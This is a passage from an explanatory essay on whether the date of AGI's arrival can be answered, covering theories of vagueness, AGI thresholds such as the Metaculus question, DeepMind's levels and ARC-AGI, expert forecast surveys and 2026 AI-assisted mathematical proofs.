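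Even epistemicists concede that their theory is hard to believe, and it seems harder still to believe about "AGI" than about "child". Vast numbers of people have used words for children for thousands of years, and they agree about nearly every case. "AGI" became popular only in this century, and experts use it in conflicting ways, so it is difficult to see how that usage could single out one day as the date it arrives.

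Supervaluationists think that nobody has settled exactly what a vague word means. "AGI" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings, and each would give AGI a definite first day. On this view, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "AGI existed by the end of the 1,000 days" is true, and "AGI existed by day 400" is neither true nor false. "There was a first day of AGI" is true, because every sharpening gives one. But "Day 400 was the first day" isn't true, and neither is the same claim about any other day, because the sharpenings give different first days.

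On this view, the question of when AGI will arrive correctly presupposes that there will be a first day, but no answer that names a day is true. An answer that names a range is true if every acceptable sharpening puts the first day within it.

Critics find it strange to say that there is a cut-off while denying that any particular day is the cut-off. Supervaluationists reply that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold, but some critics then find it unclear what they do mean. Another problem is that it may be unclear which sharpenings of "AGI" are acceptable, in which case the start and end of the 1,000 days are unclear too.

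Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Over the 1,000 days, "AGI exists" would gradually rise from 0 to 1, and "AGI doesn't exist" would fall by 0.001 a day. In the best-known version of the theory, which uses Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, an if-then statement falls short of complete truth by however much less true its second part is than its first. "If AGI doesn't exist today, it won't exist tomorrow" is therefore true to degree 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. This explains why each step of the paradox looks faultless, although 1,000 of them lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

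It is hard to explain, however, why "AGI exists" should be true to degree 0.6 on a certain day and not 0.61. In the usual theories of degrees of truth, when "AGI exists" is half true, "AGI exists and AGI doesn't exist" is also half true, whereas most people would call it simply false.

A vague word can appear in true statements about dates, whichever of these theories is right. A woman born in 1990 was a child in 1996 and an adult in 2020, so she grew up at some point between those years, although not on any particular day. If a friend asks when she grew up, "in the late 2000s" may be a good answer. Similarly, "There was no AGI in 1950" is true on all three theories, and if AGI comes, a statement like "AGI arrived in the first half of the century" will be too. Vagueness rules out a useful answer about the day AGI arrives, but we could still name the decade unless the borderline cases go on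 for decades.

When people need an exact date for adulthood, they make one up, and many laws use the eighteenth birthday. According to the encyclopedia's article on vagueness, a speaker can't make "child" mean "person under 18" just by intending it. Someone who draws such a line is using the word in a slightly different sense, and others will judge the line by whether it is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage. A stated threshold for AGI would also change the term's meaning slightly and be judged by the same standards.

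Kapoor and Narayanan could accept all of this. Adulthood matters partly because so many laws and customs attach to it, and they think nothing similar attaches to AGI. On their view, someone could correctly date AGI to the 2030s, but the date wouldn't mark an important change. The comparison with adulthood doesn't answer that objection, which depends on whether they are right about the economy, control and self-improvement.

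### Uneven abilities

The heap paradox needs a single scale, such as the number of grains, a person's height or a person's age. Some vague words, such as "red" and "AGI", depend on several scales. If one reddish patch has a purer hue and another a stronger colour, there may be no answer to which is redder. Similarly, if one system proves difficult theorems but can't learn a new job, and another learns new jobs but can't do algebra, it isn't obvious which is closer to AGI.

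AI's abilities are very uneven, so it may meet the usual definitions of AGI at widely different times. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observes in her essay *The term AGI is almost useless at ...* that if AI had progressed evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, it would have met all these definitions at about the same time.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are five domains and everyone agrees on the exact year AI reaches human level in each.

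| Year | Domain in which AI reaches human level | Domains so far | Rule that AI now satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mathematics and coding | 2 of 5 | None |
| 2028 | Office work | 3 of 5 | "Most domains" |
| 2031 | Learning on the job | 4 of 5 | "Four of five domains" |
| 2036 | Manual work | 5 of 5 | "All domains" |

One person says AGI arrived in 2028, another says 2031 and a third says 2036, though they agree on all the facts. The disputed period, from the date on the loosest serious definition to the date on the strictest, lasts eight years.

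Other rules would give other dates. Someone who thinks AGI concerns only cognitive tasks will leave out manual work, and the "all" rule then gives 2031. Someone else might average the scores. Suppose human level is 100 in every domain, and in 2026 the AI scores 300 in mathematics, 200 in coding, 60 in office work, 20 in learning on the job and 10 in manual work. The average is 118, so on this rule AGI arrives in 2026, even though the AI is below human level in three of the five domains.

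In this example, AI reaches human level in each domain in a definite year, so uneven abilities put the date of AGI in doubt even without any vagueness. An AI that improved at the same rate in everything would raise only the heap problem, in which AGI arrives during a single period but on no exact date. Real systems are likely to raise both problems, because "human level at office work" is itself vague, and so each date in the table would be inexact too.

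The two kinds of doubt also call for different treatment. Philosophers distinguish vague words from ambiguous ones, which have more than one meaning. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but that doesn't settle a borderline case of a vague word. The three people in the example are much like people using a word in different senses. Once each has said "most", "four of five" or "all", they have nothing left to argue about. Uneven abilities turn "When will AGI arrive?" into several questions, each of which may have a good answer.

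In practice, people may not be content to say that they meant different things by "AGI". Aguilera Briones likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which come from areas such as politics, art and morality. People keep arguing about how to apply the words for these concepts because they use them to express approval as well as to describe something. The same will happen with "AGI" if people treat it as an honour to award or withhold. Aguilera Briones claims only that AGI shares several features of these concepts, but on that basis he predicts that better evidence about what AI can do won't end the argument.

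Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that the study of AGI may be at the stage that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence or even on what the right questions are. A new way of thinking about intelligence could settle disputes that more data might not.

They also reply to the argument from uneven abilities. If AGI means performing *all* tasks as well as human experts, the definition makes sense however uneven AI's abilities are, because the unevenness only means that AI hasn't reached the human standard on every task yet. By this definition, AGI arrives in 2036 in the invented example, and nobody has to decide how much mathematics is worth compared with plumbing.

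This is a sound reply to anyone who says that uneven abilities make AGI incoherent, but it makes the date depend entirely on the slowest domain. If a machine surpassed people at everything except manual work in 2031, and at manual work five years later, it wouldn't be an AGI until 2036. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to have its transformative effects long before it matches people in every respect. If they're right, a date based on "all tasks" would come too late to mark those effects. And if people keep inventing new tasks, an AI could reach human level at everything and then fall short again the following year, unless somebody fixes the list.

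The definition also doesn't help much in estimating how far away AGI is. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that exceeds people in 80 per cent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent contains. In the table, AI reaches four of the five domains in five years but takes another five years to reach the last, a delay that no one could have predicted from the count alone.

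A slightly looser standard requires judgement again. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* considers defining AGI as AI that an employer would prefer to a human for almost any job. He thinks AI clearly hasn't reached this level, but he doesn't mind if people call Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI, since he sees definitions as a way of picking out important concepts. He describes present AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. People could accept this description whether or not they call present AI AGI.

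### Driving to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the approach to AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area to explain why people now disagree so much about what AGI is. People who set out from New York can share a car for most of the drive of about 2,900 miles without discussing whether they are going to San Francisco or San Jose, because the two cities are only about 50 miles apart. When they reach California they have to choose, and they may have a serious argument, but that doesn't show that the Bay Area is imaginary or that they have made no progress toward it.

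The dates in the table follow the same pattern. In 1950, 2028 was 78 years away and 2036 was 86, so the strictest definition made the wait only about a tenth longer. In 2026, the waits are two and ten years, so the same eight-year gap matters far more, making the wait five times as long. Altman made a similar point at DevDay, when he said the definitions had begun to matter so much that this "somehow" meant AGI was getting close.

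That inference is weaker than the comparison. Disagreement about definitions can grow for reasons unrelated to distance. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some system to be AGI, which gives other people a reason to dispute the definition. The destinations may also be far apart. Experts surveyed in 2023 put machines that outdo workers at every task and the full automation of labour 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which may explain part of the gap, but the two destinations still look far apart.

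Toner starts from almost the same picture as Irving but reaches a less friendly conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system was narrow, the term was useful even if people didn't specify which of those ideas they meant. The best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', so a speaker who says "AGI" may mean something that already exists while the listener imagines a machine that could run a civilisation. She recommends that people drop the word and name the particular change they expect, such as AI that does all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

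Irving's comparison explains why the term "AGI" served well enough for decades, and Toner's advice concerns what to do now that it doesn't. People can still use the term, but like travellers who have reached California on their way to "the Bay Area", they now need a more specific destination.

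## The view that a stated threshold makes the question answerable

An operational definition says which observations or tests decide whether a term applies. Once two people have chosen one for AGI, they can stop arguing about the word and wait to see when a system passes. Sam Altman doubted in 2024 that people would agree even on the year AGI arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. A forecaster would reply that they could easily agree if they wrote down a test first.

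People who object to the question can also accept a stated threshold. Even if AI improves smoothly, there will be a first day on which a system scores 90 per cent on a given exam, if one ever does. Someone who thinks that no current research leads to AGI can bet that no system will pass for a long time, or ever. But the approach helps only if somebody can write a test that is relevant to AGI and clear enough that people can agree whether a system has passed it.

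### A model Ferrari and three other tests

The best-known attempt is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Matthew Barnett (2020) opened to forecasters in August of that year. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, carries a copy with the full wording. A single AI system has to be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine;
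- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robotic parts and instructions that a person could read;
- answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, in a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and others;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer to each.

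One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car. The system also has to be unified, rather than a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it has to be able to report on its progress while it builds the car.

The question closes when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when a committee of Barnett and two AI experts votes that it does. The official date is the day someone first described the system in public, even if the judges accept it much later.

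People can agree on a test and still have little idea when a machine will pass it. In October 2025, the median forecast for the question was October 2033. In late October 2026, Metaculus's list of AI questions gave a median of 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. By early December 2026, with the question still open, the median among about 1,900 forecasters had moved almost seven months earlier, to 15 April 2030.

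The clairvoyant in the clarity test could easily say whether a system had scored 90 per cent. But someone has to judge whether a robot built the car "satisfactorily", and Metaculus staff have to decide whether the Turing test was good enough. The committee is a sensible fallback, because a clairvoyant who couldn't say whether the car was satisfactory could still say how the three members would vote.

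The model-car requirement may have a large effect on the date. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, but under this one a machine that outperformed every living scientist wouldn't count if it couldn't assemble a model kit. Someone must also have revised the wording after the question opened in 2020, since it specifies a circa-2021 kit, so the earliest forecasters may have been predicting something slightly different.

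### Levels without a pass mark

Researchers at Google DeepMind preferred a scale to a single threshold. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares their "Levels of AGI" with the standard levels of driving automation, which gave people a clear way to discuss progress in self-driving cars. The scale rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). For example, the chess computer Deep Blue had very high performance but no generality.

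| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
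| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. For example, a machine's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The tasks that count include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many existing definitions. They place OpenAI's definition, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, nearer to Exceptional AGI, so two companies could both announce "AGI" and mean systems two levels apart.

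The levels don't yet give a date for AGI, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many a system has to pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since individual people are also bad at some things. Showing that a system hasn't reached a given level of AGI is much easier, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

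In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a second DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) addresses which tasks to use. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same broad set of tasks under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of the people the system beats.

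The result is a profile of ten percentiles, so a high score in mathematics doesn't make up for a low score in learning. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work, and that one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but many capable people would still fall below the median in at least one.

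In another respect, the newer standard is lower. Burnell and colleagues compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 levels compared them with people skilled at each task. A machine could be better at solving problems than the typical adult in that sample but worse than almost anyone who does it for a living.

DeepMind's framework doesn't specify which profile of abilities would amount to AGI. Even a system in the 99th percentile for every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The published profiles are hypothetical, and good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were largely missing. DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026 and launched a contest to build the evaluations it needs (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring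 progress toward AGI*).

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. The paper assigns 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and sets the pass mark for AGI at 100.

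| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
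| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The totals give no basis for dating a score of 100. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three or four years, but 23 of them are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, in which GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could have a total of 90 and still be unable to remember anything new, which they compare to amnesia.

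They also admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Different weights would change GPT-5's score but not the date on which a system passed, because a system with full marks on everything gets 100 under any set of weights.

The grader matters more, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks in words, with examples, and invite people to test systems by hand with the best material available. Two careful graders could reach different totals and so name different dates. As of August 2026, their website for the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed early in 2026 that newer models would do better, especially on memory, if developers connected them to suitable software. He doubted that even 100 points would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to test.

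His remark about software points to a difference between the two frameworks. Suppose a system can't store new memories but keeps notes in a file and looks them up when needed. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its built-in tools, as one might test a person who is allowed a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. The same system could therefore do well on memory in the first framework and badly in the second, though both aim to compare machines with people on about ten mental abilities.

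### Running out of hard tasks

François Chollet, a computer scientist and former Google engineer, suggests that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion needs no list of tasks. It reflects his view that intelligence is how efficiently something acquires new skills, so a high score on a familiar task proves little.

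Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI series, show how the criterion works in practice. In the first, from 2019, the solver sees a few examples of patterns on grids of coloured squares and must complete a new one. OpenAI's o3 did far better on it than earlier models. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that o3 cost about $30 a task in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Aguilera Briones notes that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on the private problems of the second version. By late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score before the end of the year to be about 96.5 per cent.

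By then there was a third version, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it has to work out what to do over many steps. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Later models have scored higher. By Chollet's criterion, AGI hadn't arrived when systems beat the second version, because it was still possible to write a third.

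The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that there is nothing general about ARC, calling it "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, another computer scientist, thought that the first version might only measure how well a model recognises images, because older language models solved similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. These are good objections to treating an ARC score as a measure of AGI, but they weaken the criterion less, because it doesn't depend on any particular puzzle.

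Under this criterion, one task that people find easy and AI can't do is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, but failure to think of one may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. The criterion could also be too strict. People fall for optical illusions that a camera and a ruler would expose, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A machine with one odd blind spot might keep failing some easy task long after it could do everyone's job. A forecaster could address both problems, for instance by asking when a panel with six months and a fixed budget will first fail to produce 100 tasks that nine in ten adults can do and the best AI can't. That question would have an answer, but the length of the search and the size of the budget would be fairly arbitrary.

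### How much the wording matters

The forecasts differ even more than the definitions.

| Milestone | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI system, an easier companion to the Metaculus question | Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First "general" AI system | Metaculus forecasters, December 2026 | April 2030 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
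| The same milestone, on the same assumption | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The last two rows come from a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They called the first milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the second full automation of labour. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

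A job consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. The time employers would need to adopt the machines shouldn't explain the 69-year gap, because respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption for both milestones. It seems more likely that respondents imagined something harder when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

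Framing also affected the answers when the milestone stayed the same. Researchers can ask for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50 per cent, or for the chance of HLMI by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The median date for HLMI had come forward by 13 years since the previous survey, a year earlier, so a change in phrasing could matter as much as a year of news about AI.

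Framing effects make the forecasts less reliable, but they don't make the question unanswerable. The day when machines can first do every task better and more cheaply than workers doesn't depend on how a survey question is worded. The effects do show that many experts have no settled opinion about that day, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the median forecast.

The 2026 figures of 2047 and 2050 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record at predicting events. In April and May, the institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms professionals who are better than 90 per cent of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in a single occupation would delay this milestone, whereas a system could meet the Metaculus criteria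 without being able to do any job.

The panel also gave its dates on the assumption that the milestone comes this century. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it won't, and names 2050 as the median date if it does. That expert gives the milestone only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of the remaining 80 per cent, so without the assumption the expert's median would be later.

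Different people answered at different times, so wording can't explain the whole gap between 2030 and 2050. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree about timelines even when they share a definition. One would expect such disagreement if stating a threshold makes the question clear but leaves it hard to answer.

### Forecasts that came due

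Nobody can yet check the forecasts in the table, but people have checked many narrower ones. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

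Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the figure was $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. Even a question about the word "AGI" can be easy to settle if it concerns what somebody says. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was no.

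None of this required anyone to agree on what AGI is. It also gives some reason to think the dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late, since the experts and superforecasters whom Todd scored had recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. The inference is only moderately strong, because revenue and mathematics scores are what AI companies work hardest to raise, and the last occupation to be automated may be one they have hardly tried to automate.

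### A different question from the one people asked

A stated threshold may, like Turing's game, answer a different question from the one people were asking. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* invites people to bet on whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will deserve to be called AGI. In April 2026 bettors gave a 76 per cent chance that it won't. Very few people had bet, so the figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable, because a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass all four tests.

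The best reply is to choose the threshold based on what people wanted to know. Todd thinks the human level is a natural threshold because of what might change there. An AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive. One that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and might speed up economic growth in a way that electricity and computers did not. Kapoor and Narayanan would deny that reaching this level has such effects, but they could still agree with Todd on whether a system had reached it.

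Todd prefers to name a particular change. His examples include AI that can automate coding, AI research, most remote work, or the production of its own chips and solar panels. Early in 2026 he estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. A government worried about runaway progress needs a date for that change, while someone choosing a career may care more about when AI can do most remote work.

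This reply works for anyone who can say what they care about. But if someone wants to know when machines will be truly intelligent and won't accept any test as a substitute, their question is still too unclear to answer with a date.

Some people also have a stake in which substitute is adopted. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also sets when someone can announce its arrival, which may affect company valuations and trigger regulation. He compares a definition from an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it. The content may be sound, but outsiders have reason to be suspicious. Google DeepMind produced both the levels and the ten faculties, and a developer's own statement, if credible, can settle the Metaculus question. Burnell and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for an independent third party to audit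 both the tasks and the results.

### Tests that become targets

A published threshold gives developers a target, and a system can improve on a test without improving much at anything else, sometimes because it has already seen the answers. Science News reports that when o3 solved more than a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, an impressive result at the time, OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its data during development. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release.

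Burnell and colleagues therefore want to keep the test questions private. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. These measures should catch a system that has memorised answers. They won't stop developers from training a system on thousands of problems of the same type, but that isn't always cheating, because a system that can then solve new and varied problems has learned something useful.

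A harder problem is that a good exam result may not carry over to work. David Rein, a computer scientist at the evaluation group METR, told Science News that benchmark results are reasonable for comparing models but provide little information about real-world ability. One study suggested that GPT-4 could diagnose patients better than doctors, but more detailed research found that similar models did far worse than doctors in tests that imitated real conditions.

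The remedies also conflict with forecasters' need for fixed rules. People answering a question about the 2030s have to know now what they are predicting, but a test has to keep changing to stay hard to game. One option is to fix the procedure and let the tasks vary, for example by naming an independent body and stating how it will write new tests each year. Forecasters would then have to predict how strict that body will be, as well as how good the machines will get.

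### What "most economically valuable work" measures

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work that people pay for, rather than exams or puzzles. Todd interprets this definition to mean an AI that employers would prefer for almost any job.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that the definition describes the world as much as the machine. Morris and colleagues had already suggested a fix, which was to distinguish between replacing workers and being able to replace them. If AGI requires only the ability, a system can qualify even if the law or public opinion reserves a job for people. Morris and colleagues also note that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price.

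The repair is good, but ability can't always be clearly separated from circumstances. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as an expert at its one task because it drew better than most people. They say it may have been only competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

Falling prices cause another problem. Suppose a country's work is worth $100 billion a year, and AI learns to do half of it, by value, better than people. If the price of that half then falls by 90 per cent and people buy no more of it than before, it is worth $5 billion out of a new total of $55 billion. AI now outperforms people at half of the work measured at the old prices, but at only 9 per cent measured at current prices. AI could take over one kind of work after another in this way for many years and never outperform people at most economically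 valuable work.

Statisticians who measure inflation handle a similar difficulty by fixing a basket of goods in a base year. A forecaster could likewise ask when AI will first be able to do the work that earned more than half of all wages in 2025, for less money and at least as well as the people who did it. The answer would no longer depend on what AI does to prices or on which jobs the law reserves for people. Testers would still have to find out how well a system could do jobs that nobody has let it try.

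## Whether present methods lead to general intelligence

The attempted proof that machine learning can't produce a humanlike mind failed, so anyone who says that no current research leads to AGI has to argue from evidence. AI companies and their critics produced a lot of evidence in 2026, but much of it hardly bears on the claim, because a result favours one side only if the two sides expected different results. For example, someone who thinks language models won't lead to AGI and someone who thinks AGI is three years away both expect next year's model to beat this year's on most benchmarks.

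Critics and supporters of present methods do predict some different results. Roitblat predicted in 2025 that neither existing nor "foreseeable" generative models would solve insight problems that nobody had solved before. LeCun expects language models to fail in situations unlike their training examples, because they can't predict the results of their actions. People who think present methods are enough, or nearly enough, expect each new model to have fewer such failures. If the critics are right, scores should keep rising in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while AI makes little progress at work that needs judgement or at learning on the job.

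### Proofs that nobody had found before

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of Roitblat's prediction because they have no published answers for a model to repeat. They also avoid his main complaint about benchmarks, that the answers are already known. A system that passes a benchmark may know the subject or may only have seen the answers. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known answer.

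Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, according to Linford's *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (2026). Alpöge gave guidance on the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

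Although the proof was long, it needed general arguments, like the colour argument for the checkerboard. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many numbers, so nobody could prove it by checking cases one at a time, as one might try every arrangement of dominoes. On 25 November a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth as long, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed that it works too. Roitblat could still reply that Alpöge found the approach that made a search possible and Claude carried out the search.

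He could say the same of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which could amount to a century of work by a single agent. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that these agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, and that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify the result.

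The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did an enormous amount of work on an approach that people had supplied. In November he and Alpöge released their own proof of blow-up without outside force, in which AI again did much of the work, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

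A third proof is better evidence against Roitblat. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. People had posed the conjecture, chosen to work on it and built the system. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) reports that human experts then went through the proof and understood it.

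Other results make it unlikely that these were flukes. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Anthropic posted a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP and credits it to a Claude model. Linford's *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (2026) describes the VP versus VNP problem as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP.

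Astra itself produced smaller advances. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

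Roitblat rightly warns that success doesn't reveal its cause, but success does refute a claim that it was impossible. Unless people supplied every important idea in all these proofs, his prediction about insight problems was wrong.

His broader claim, that people set up the problems, still holds. Mathematicians had stated each of these famous problems precisely, and Lean can definitively check whether a proof works. People can also contribute in ways that are easy to overlook. Roitblat cites a study that compared doctors with a language model working alone, but the researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt. Outsiders need a record of the work to find out how much people contributed to a proof. OpenAI published proofs and an abridged version of Astra's reasoning for both prime-gap results.

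### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan a way to win. The games require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve all of them. In May 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, analysed two leading models, and both scored below 0.5 per cent. Four months later Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the set-up.

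The set-ups differ in their "harness", which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that determines its tools and what it remembers between requests. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

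| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
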